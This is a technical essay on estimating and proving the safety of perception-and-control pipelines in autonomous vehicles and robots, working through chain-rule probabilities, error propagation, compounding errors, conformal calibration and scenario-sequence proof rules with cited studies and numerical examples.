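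With such a backup, P(D | not U) is 1 when a missed obstacle is the only fault. The proof also assumes that the sensors and brakes work and that obstacles stand still or move away from the car. An earlier design, Perception Simplex, brakes for any obstacle in view. Bansal and colleagues reduce unnecessary braking by letting the backup use the learned system's lane detector, so it can ignore obstacles outside the car's path.

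This makes the backup vulnerable to lane-detection faults. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault makes the car's final command unsafe, f₂ the same probability for an obstacle-detection fault, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault misleads the backup. The formulas below apply when both the lane detector and the learned obstacle detector are faulty. The last column uses the invented values f₁ = 0.3, f₂ = 0.8 and f₃ = 0.5.

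| Design | Probability of an unsafe command | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No backup | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 0.86 |
| Backup that ignores lanes | f₁ | 0.30 |
| Backup that uses lanes | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 0.58 |

Bansal and colleagues accept the higher risk because neither backup's guarantee covers a lane fault, which is dangerous in any case. Whether this is a good trade depends on how often both detectors fail together. They call the detectors independent because neither uses the other's output, but both use the same sensor data, so heavy rain could impair both at once. They also prove that the backup must not use any component that feeds the learned obstacle detector, because a fault in that component could disable both the detector and its backup.

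### Different mistakes, different consequences

P(D | not U) averages over every kind of perception failure. When perception chooses from a list of labels, engineers can separate these kinds with a confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each label for each true state. They then calculate how likely the vehicle is to stay safe after each combination of true state and label, and weight the results by how often each combination occurs.

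A simpler version of this table can divide the 290 perception failures in the running example into three invented types.

| Perception failure | Runs | Safe | Share safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the car ahead | 90 | 9 | 0.10 |
| Overestimates the gap | 80 | 24 | 0.30 |
| Underestimates the gap | 120 | 112 | 0.93 |
| All | 290 | 145 | 0.50 |

Suppose a new version of perception avoids 100 of the underestimates but misses the car ahead in 30 more runs. Failures fall from 290 to 220, so P(U) rises from 0.971 to 0.978. If the controller behaves as before, joint success rises by about 70 runs in 10,000. But unsafe runs also rise, from 194 to about 215, because the avoided underestimates were mostly harmless and the additional misses are dangerous. A team that judged perception by the chain-rule product would approve this change even though it makes the vehicle less safe.

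An early test of the approach used TaxiNet, a network for taxiing aircraft. Păsăreanu and colleagues (2023) replaced the camera and the network with a random choice of label, using probabilities from confusion matrices, and calculated the chance of the aircraft leaving the taxiway. Such a model usually treats errors on successive images as independent. But a network that misreads one image of an unusual taxiway will probably misread the next, and consecutive mistakes can do much more harm than the same number spread over a journey.

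### Patterns of missed detections

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, therefore define failure by a sequence of mistakes. Their safety case lists dangerous driving scenarios and, for each one, the pattern of misperceptions that could cause a crash. The chain rule then gives

P(crash) = P(crash | pattern and scenario) × P(pattern | scenario) × P(scenario).

Here the engineer multiplies the probabilities of things going wrong, so an isolated missed detection adds nothing to the crash probability if the rest of the vehicle can compensate for it. The engineer also has to show that a crash is impossible in the scenario unless the pattern occurs, and needs a separate bound for scenarios missing from the list.

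In the worked example, a car approaches a stopped car at up to 40 kilometres an hour. A detector processes ten laser scans, or frames, a second, and a tracker keeps tracking a detected car until the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames. Physical analysis and simulation showed that, in the worst case, the moving car will crash if it stops braking for 0.48 seconds, which rounds up to five frames. The detector must therefore miss the stopped car in at least 9 + 5 = 14 frames to cause a crash. An approach lasts at most 55 frames.

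Salay and colleagues measured how often the detector missed the car ahead in single frames. They used the upper end of a 99% confidence interval for that rate in a binomial distribution to bound the chance of 14 or more misses. They did this separately for crowded scenes, defined as those with more than ten objects within 40 metres.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
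| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper bound on the miss rate | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Bound on 14 or more misses | 0.0000115 | 0.00206 |
| Upper bound on the share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |

Weighting the two bounds by how common each kind of scene is gives 0.0000998 per approach. Salay and colleagues then make deliberately pessimistic assumptions: 14 misses always cause a crash, and a stopped car waits at every intersection, with one intersection every 500 metres. The result is a bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame, which looks stronger than it is because a frame lasts only a tenth of a second. The bound per approach is about 1 in 10,000, which allows a crash roughly every 5,000 kilometres.

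Crowded scenes contribute 89% of the bound because their sample is small, even though the detector missed fewer cars in them. With only three misses in 67 frames, the normal approximation behind the 11% upper limit is also poor. An exact binomial interval at the same confidence gives an upper limit of about 15.5%, which makes the final bound about 16 times higher, at about 3.5 × 10⁻⁶. A few hundred more crowded frames would probably improve this safety case more than a better detector would.

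The larger problem is that the binomial calculation assumes that misses in successive frames are independent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this fails for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once is likely to keep missing it. If the detector always missed one stopped car in a thousand, the chance of 14 misses would be at least 0.001, ten times their bound. At the extreme, the measured miss rate of 5.2% could come from a detector that always misses 5.2% of cars and never misses the others. Single-frame tests cannot distinguish this detector from one with independent misses, so the engineer needs complete recordings of approaches to many different cars.

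### Errors that raise later error rates

Pan and colleagues model the opposite case, in which the effect of an error fades. A downstream module makes errors at a base rate λ₀, and each upstream error raises the rate for a while. In the form they use for a numerical test, the rate at time t is

λ(t) = λ₀ + Σ αβ exp[−β(t − tⱼ)],

where the sum covers the upstream errors at earlier times tⱼ. On average each upstream error causes α extra downstream errors, and β sets how quickly the effect disappears.

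In the test, two upstream modules each make 0.2 errors per unit of time, λ₀ is 0.5, and α and β are both 0.3. The average downstream rate is 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, and about 19% of downstream errors come from upstream. The effect of an upstream error halves every 2.3 units of time. Errors aren't labeled by source, but under the model, the probability that a downstream error is the module's own is λ₀ / λ(t). Just after one isolated upstream error, this is 0.5 / 0.59, or about 85%.

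Estimating the model from a long record is slow because any upstream error might have caused any later downstream one. Pan and colleagues divide the record into windows and look for causes only within each window. With windows of 50 time units, the estimates of λ₀ and α were close to the true values. With windows of 10 units, the estimate of α was 0.25 instead of 0.3 and that of λ₀ was 0.533 instead of 0.5, because the method counted some propagated errors as the downstream module's own.

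They also injected errors into two object detectors in a driving simulator, one using camera images and one using laser scans, and counted errors in the module that locates the objects. The injection probabilities represented the weather, from zero in clear conditions to 0.6 for both detectors in fog. In four scenarios the weather stayed the same for 200 seconds. In three others, they simulated intermittent snow, rain or fog by injecting errors only from 50 to 100 seconds and from 150 to 200 seconds. They ran each scenario 30 times, fitted the models to the first 180 seconds and predicted the number of errors in the last 20.

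In steady weather, their model did about as well as three standard reliability models that ignore propagation, and its predictions were clearly better in intermittent weather. But this comparison put the standard models at a disadvantage, because their error rates depend at most on elapsed time. Their data covered 80 seconds with injections and 100 without, while all of the final 20 seconds had injections. A simple model that accounted for when the weather was bad might have closed much of the gap.

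The simulator also let Pan and colleagues inject the upstream errors themselves, so they knew that those errors came first. In road data, glare could disturb a detector and, a moment later, the module that locates objects. The model would then count the second error as propagated from the first, and an engineer might try to shield the downstream module from upstream errors even though glare caused both errors.

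Sinha and colleagues (2025) separated these explanations for language models in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They had models look up numbers and keep a running total over many simple steps, and they altered the record of each model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of mistakes. Models made more errors after a record with many mistakes than after a correct record of the same length, so task length could not explain the difference. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it.

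The exponential decay in Pan and colleagues' model suits a vehicle that receives fresh sensor data many times a second, because new readings soon replace a bad one. A wrong answer in a language model's conversation, however, stays there until someone corrects or deletes it. A test that starts every step from a correct history therefore measures success given upstream success, and may be a poor guide to how the model performs after its first mistake.

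## What happens when the modules run in a feedback loop

A vehicle's position and speed also depend on what happened at earlier time steps. If perception places the car too far to the left, the controller steers right, and the next camera image comes from a different part of the lane. Perception is upstream of the controller only within one time step, because the controller's action affects the input to perception at the next step.

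### The chain rule over time

The chain rule extends to a whole drive. Let p(t) be the chance that step t is safe, given that every earlier step was safe. The chance of T safe steps is then

p(1) × p(2) × … × p(T).

This is exact, however strongly the steps depend on each other. If every factor has the same value, the product shrinks quickly:

| Chance that each step is safe | 1,000 steps | 36,000 steps |
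|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.37 | about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 0.9999 | 0.90 | 0.027 |
| 0.99999 | 0.990 | 0.70 |
| 0.999999 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

At ten steps a second, an hour of driving takes 36,000 steps. A 99% chance of a safe hour requires a failure rate of at most about one in 3.6 million steps. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 10.7 million independent steps without a failure, or about 300 hours of driving. Testing whole one-hour drives also takes about 300 hours, so counting steps saves no testing and adds the assumption that steps are independent.

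### Why a one-step estimate does not carry over

In the running example, a single pass through perception and control has a joint success probability of 0.9661. Raising this to the power of 100 gives a chance of only 0.032 for ten seconds of driving. But the light seldom changes within ten seconds. If it stays the same throughout and the steps are otherwise independent, joint success has probability 0.989 at each step in clear light and 0.76 in glare, so the chance of 100 successes is

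0.9 × 0.989¹⁰⁰ + 0.1 × 0.76¹⁰⁰ = 0.298.

The first factor in the chain is still 0.9661, but the second is already 0.971, and later ones approach 0.989. Drives in glare fail early, so a long run of successes is evidence that the light is clear. Using 0.9661 for every step here makes the estimate much too low.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose a car is either in the centre of its lane or at the edge. From the centre, it moves to the edge with probability 0.01 per step and cannot leave the lane directly. From the edge, it returns to the centre with probability 0.1, leaves the lane with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays there. A control team that tests only single steps from the centre will never see a failure.

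In a real drive that starts in the centre, the chance of leaving the lane, given that the car has not yet left it, is 0 at the first step, 0.001 at the second and 0.0018 at the third. It settles at about 0.0049, because about 5% of the cars still in the lane are then at the edge. Fewer than 1% of cars complete 1,000 steps. "No failure so far" is a weak condition because it includes cars that would crash after one more bad estimate.

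### Breaking the circle by induction

Perception is usually most accurate near the lane centre, where most of its training images come from, and the car stays near the centre as long as perception is accurate. An engineer who uses each statement to justify the other has not proved that the car stays near the centre, because both statements would still be true if the car were off the road and its estimates were useless.

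Induction over time steps removes the circularity. The engineer has to show three things:

1. The car is near the centre at the first step.
2. If the car is near the centre at any step, perception's estimate at that step is accurate.
3. If the car is near the centre and the estimate is accurate, the car is near the centre at the next step.

The first two statements imply that the first estimate is accurate, the third then implies that the car is near the centre at the second step, and so on. Perception contracts use the same argument when they require the vehicle to stay in an invariant set of safe states.

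The argument works because accuracy at each step depends on the car's current position and affects only its next position. "Near" must also mean the same distance throughout. If the car starts within 1 metre of the centre but the controller guarantees only that it will be within 1.1 metres afterwards, statement 2 may not apply at the next step.

With probabilities, each statement must hold for every position near the centre and every possible history. If perception then fails with probability at most a and control fails with probability at most b, the chance of T successful steps is at least

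[(1 − a) × (1 − b)]ᵀ.

A failure rate averaged over test positions is not enough, because the car may spend more of its time where perception fails. Suppose perception fails 2% of the time in the outermost twentieth of the permitted positions and never elsewhere. If the test positions are evenly spread, the average failure rate is 0.1%. On a sloping road that keeps the car in that outermost twentieth half the time, the rate is 1%.

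### Compounding errors

Imitation learning trains a program to act by copying an expert, such as a human driver. The usual statistical methods assume that training and test inputs come from the same distribution. Ross and Bagnell (2010) point out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that this assumption is false when the learner's actions affect its later inputs. They show that the learner's errors compound, and that the bound on its regret (how much worse it performs than the expert) grows with the square of the task's length.

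The standard argument assumes that the learner departs from the expert's action with probability ε, averaged over the states the expert visits, and that the loss at each step is between 0 and 1. It assumes nothing about how the learner behaves in states the expert never visits.

Until its first mistake, the learner follows a path that the expert could have taken, so ε applies. After that mistake, every remaining step could cost 1. If the error rate is ε at each step, the expected extra cost is at most

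ε × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1) / 2.

If ε is only an average over the steps, all the errors might occur at the first step. The learner then makes a mistake there with probability Tε and may lose all T steps, so the bound is T²ε. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the bound is 10 lost steps. If each mistake led to only one lost step, the expected loss would be 0.1 steps.

The quadratic growth comes from counting the bad steps after a mistake. The chance of making any mistake is at most Tε, which grows linearly with T, so an engineer who counts a drive as failed after one mistake needs only the linear bound. If the learner could always return to the expert's path within five steps, the expected loss would also grow linearly, to about 0.5 in this example.

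Even the linear bound is hard to apply to a perception pipeline. A learner that has made no mistakes has taken exactly the expert's actions, but perception can succeed at every step and still be off by up to a metre each time. So even before any module has failed, the car may drift away from the path it would have followed with perfect estimates. A control team that calibrated on that path has no valid error rate for the car's new position.

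Ross and Bagnell propose two algorithms that train over several episodes of interaction, so the learner can encounter the consequences of its own actions. A control team can do the equivalent by calibrating with the real perception module in the loop.

### Keeping the car near the training data

A controller can also limit how far the vehicle strays from conditions covered by the training data. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, consider a vehicle with known linear dynamics and a learned module that estimates its position from images. They assume the module's error changes smoothly with position, so it stays small near well-sampled training positions. They design the controller to keep the vehicle in the region where that error bound holds.

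A simplified example shows how this breaks the circle. Suppose perception's error is at most 0.1 metres at the training positions and grows by at most 0.5 metres for each metre away from them. The planned path runs through those positions, and the controller keeps the car within 1.2 times the largest error so far. If the car has never been more than 0.3 metres from the path, its next distance is at most

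1.2 × (0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.3 metres.

A car that starts within 0.3 metres therefore stays within that distance. If the controller doubled the errors, a car 0.3 metres away could move to 0.5 metres, then 0.7, and no limit would hold. For a limit to hold, the controller's factor multiplied by the growth rate of the error must be less than one.

If its assumptions hold, this guarantee covers every step of the trajectory and has no failure probability. Geng and colleagues also describe perception as the true quantity plus an error, because this lets them bound the error without modelling the camera. But smoothness is a demanding assumption for a neural network, which may misread one image after handling a very similar one correctly. In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) include this work among methods whose assumptions about perception they consider unrealistic for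 deployment.

### Proof rules for sequences of scenarios

Watson and colleagues allow perception to fail and calculate how the risk develops. For the taxiing network TaxiNet, they divide the aircraft's position and heading into 15 states and add an error state that the aircraft cannot leave. The aircraft enters the error state when it is more than 8 metres from the centreline or more than 35 degrees off course.

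Each kind of lighting has its own Markov chain, which combines perception's confusion matrix with the controller and the dynamics. A scenario is 20 steps in one kind of light. For every starting state, a scenario's summary gives the chance of an error during the scenario and the chance of ending in each of the other states. Multiplying the summaries of successive scenarios gives these chances for the whole sequence.

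The table shows the highest chance of an error over two scenarios when the aircraft has a probability of at least 0.9 of starting in the central range of positions and headings.

| First 20 steps, then next 20 | Chance of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, dark | 0.551 |
| Light drawn afresh at every step | 0.307 |

Darkness is more dangerous at the start than at the end, presumably because many aircraft that survive the dark scenario are badly positioned when they enter the bright one. A single success rate for each scenario would not capture this effect.

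When nobody knows the sequence in advance, Watson and colleagues use three proof rules:

- **Two scenarios:** If the first fails with probability at most ε₁, and the surviving runs meet the starting condition under which the second fails with probability at most ε₂, the pair fails with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂).
- **Repetition:** If a scenario fails with probability at most ε and its survivors meet its own starting condition, k repetitions fail with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.
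- **Any order:** If several scenarios share one such condition and one ε, the same bound covers every sequence of k of them.

Unlike the condition "no failure so far", the starting condition restricts the distribution of states among the surviving aircraft, so it can rule out a group in which too many are close to failure.

In Watson and colleagues' two-state example, a scenario fails with probability 0.2 from the first state and 0.1 from the second. The condition is that neither state has a probability above 0.7, and the surviving runs always satisfy it again. They give ε as 0.15, but if a run starts in the first state with probability 0.7, it fails with probability 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17. 0.15 would be correct if the condition limited the first state's probability to at most 0.5, which would also hold again for the surviving runs. With ε = 0.17, the rule guarantees that at least 0.83¹⁰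 = 15.5% of runs survive ten scenarios, while the exact figure from that worst start is 19.8%.

One way to find a condition automatically is to choose a value of ε and require every possible next scenario to fail with probability at most ε. A solver then checks whether the survivors still meet that requirement. This check usually succeeded, but for left turns by a simulated racing car it failed at every value of ε tried, from 0.02 to 0.13. A car with an acceptable risk at one left turn could face a higher risk at the next.

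For TaxiNet in bright light, an ε of 0.01 limits the chance of an error to 9.6% over ten scenarios, or 200 steps. For any mixture of bright and dark scenarios, ε is 0.306, and the limit reaches 84% after five scenarios. For the racing car on tracks made of right turns and straight segments, ε is 0.13, so the limit for four segments is 42.7%. The exact calculation for four right turns from a good start gives at most 6.9%. Much of the difference arises because a single ε has to cover every order of segments and every permitted start.

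The rules extend these probabilities from a scenario to a whole sequence. Like the earlier TaxiNet model, the calculation assumes that errors on successive images are independent once the state and the lighting are known, so the true risk can be higher. Watson and colleagues advise caution about their error probabilities because these come from highly simplified models.

### Bounding the errors of a whole trajectory

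Geng and colleagues don't multiply probabilities across steps, because their 95% guarantee covers a whole trajectory. The car can be outside its calculated set at a given step only if perception exceeded its error bound at that step or earlier, which happens in at most 5% of runs.

Geng and colleagues get the bounds by applying conformal prediction to whole runs. For each region of the state space, they record the largest perception error in every calibration run that visits it. They then divide the permitted 5% failure probability among the regions and choose a bound for each. The regions' failure probabilities sum to at most 5%, which limits the failure probability for the whole trajectory even if errors at different steps are correlated.

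The engineer could instead divide the 5% among the time steps, but with 90 steps, each share would be so small that finite bounds at every step would require at least 1,799 calibration runs. Geng and colleagues had 1,500 for Mountain Car, after using another 500 to choose the regions. If seven regions share the 5% equally, each needs only 139 runs that visit it for a finite bound, although more runs make the bounds more reliable.

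Bounds based on region also suit perception errors that vary with position. Blurred images caused much larger errors at some positions on the hill than at others, so these bounds could be tight where perception worked well. But with two regions, the calculated sets were over 70% wider in total than those of the older method, whose bounds change with time. They were narrower only with four or more regions.

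The calibration runs used the same controller and perception network as the test runs, so they included the states that the two modules produce together. A new controller would need new calibration runs. Both the calibration and test runs contained blurred images, so the experiment does not show what happens if conditions change after calibration. Geng and colleagues describe the blurred images as a test under distribution shift because the network had trained on clear images.

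Extending the guarantee to a longer drive brings the circularity back. If the racing car takes four corners, adding the four 5% failure probabilities gives an upper limit of 20% on the chance of failure. This limit holds only if the car enters every corner with the same distribution of positions as in the calibration runs. Starting somewhere inside the permitted area is not enough, because the 95% is an average over starting positions. The engineer would need a condition on the distribution of positions at the end of each corner, like the one in Watson and colleagues' rules.

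### Calibrating over every position in a room

When an engineer calibrates with the controller in the loop and then uses the results to correct perception, the robot visits different states than it did during calibration. Scarbro and colleagues met the same problem with their shield. Dixit and colleagues call it closed-loop distribution shift. They look for a correction that does not depend on the robot's path, rather than recalibrating repeatedly.

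Dixit and colleagues study a robot that has to cross a room without hitting any chairs. A pre-trained network draws boxes around the chairs, and the researchers enlarge the boxes. For each calibration room, they find the smallest enlargement that makes the boxes cover every visible chair from all 2,000 sampled positions. They then use conformal prediction to choose an enlargement that should be sufficient in a new room. Because each room's enlargement is set by its worst position, the result still holds for a different planner that uses the same positions.

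With 400 simulated calibration rooms and a permitted failure rate of 15%, the boxes had to grow by 0.75 metres on each side. With 99% confidence over the calibration data, perception covers the visible chairs from every sampled position in at least 85% of new rooms. In those rooms, a safe planner avoids collisions for the whole run.

Such large boxes could leave the robot no way through. But if the boxes are correct from every position, each chair must lie inside the occupied area from every view so far. The robot can keep only the overlap of these areas, so the free space grows as it moves. Keeping only the overlap adds no risk, because the 85% guarantee already covers all the views together. If each view had a separate failure probability, every new overlap would add another chance of erasing a real chair from the map.

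In 100 new simulated rooms, the robot had no collisions. Dixit and colleagues also tested a correction based on perception's average performance over positions, which enlarged the boxes by only 0.05 metres. They then changed the planner to put ten times as much weight on the remaining distance to the goal:

| Correction and planner | Runs with a missed obstacle | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
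| Average over positions, original planner | 54% | 14% |
| Average over positions, changed planner | 64% | 2% |
| Worst position, original planner | 0% | 0% |
| Worst position, changed planner | 2% | 0% |

The 54% partly reflects how errors are counted, not only closed-loop shift. The average-based correction limits the error rate per view, but a run in the table is bad if perception misses an obstacle at any time. With an error rate of 15% per view, about 80% of runs with ten independent views would include at least one error, even without shift. The rise from 54% to 64% is better evidence of a shift, because only the planner changed. Collisions fell at the same time, so missed obstacles are not always in the robot's way.

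On a real four-legged robot, the worst-position method was safe in 27 of 30 rooms, while the average-based method led to a collision in half of them. This result is consistent with the promised 85% success rate, but 30 runs are too few to confirm it, since the 95% lower bound is only about 76%. The method also assumes that obstacles do not move, but people move and may react to the robot.

### When a pedestrian reacts to the plan

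A pedestrian may slow down because a car is approaching, so the car's plan affects the behaviour the car has to predict. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) addresses this in model predictive control, where the car plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action and plans again. A neural network predicts the pedestrian's path from the current situation and the car's proposed actions. The method assumes the car observes everyone's position perfectly, so the uncertainty is about behaviour.

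The method divides the network's inputs into regions and calculates an error bound for each. A new driving policy can change which situations occur within a region, so the method assumes that the distribution of prediction errors changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance between inputs. Multiplying that rate by the region's diameter gives an upper bound on the total variation distance between the region's error distributions during calibration and in use. The method then adds this bound to the required coverage.

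For example, suppose the permitted failure probability is 5% and the distribution changes by at most 0.1 per metre. In a region 0.2 metres across, the shift is at most 0.02, so the engineer uses the 97% error bound instead of the 95% one. In a region 0.5 metres across, the shift could reach 0.05, which equals the permitted failure probability, so the method gives no guarantee. Smaller regions reduce the shift but contain less data.

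The error bound and the plan still depend on each other. The algorithm fixes the bounds, finds a plan, then looks up the bounds that apply to that plan. If the plan is unsafe under its new bounds, the algorithm returns the previous plan, which has already passed this check. Otherwise it may keep looking for a plan that does better on the planning objective. The algorithm needs a safe, conservative plan to start from, just as induction over time needs a safe first state.

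Wang and colleagues report success rates above 99.5% in simulated driving among pedestrians and, in scenes with several pedestrians, higher average speeds than the comparison methods. The formal guarantee limits the chance of a violation at each planned step separately, which is weaker than a guarantee for the whole trajectory. With a limit of 5% per step, the failure probabilities over 20 steps add up to 100%, which leaves no useful guarantee for the complete plan. A 95% guarantee for the plan would require a limit of 0.25% per step, and the possible shift in each region would have to be even smaller. This is hardest to achieve where a pedestrian may suddenly switch from waiting to crossing, because a small change in the car's position can then change the whole distribution of errors.
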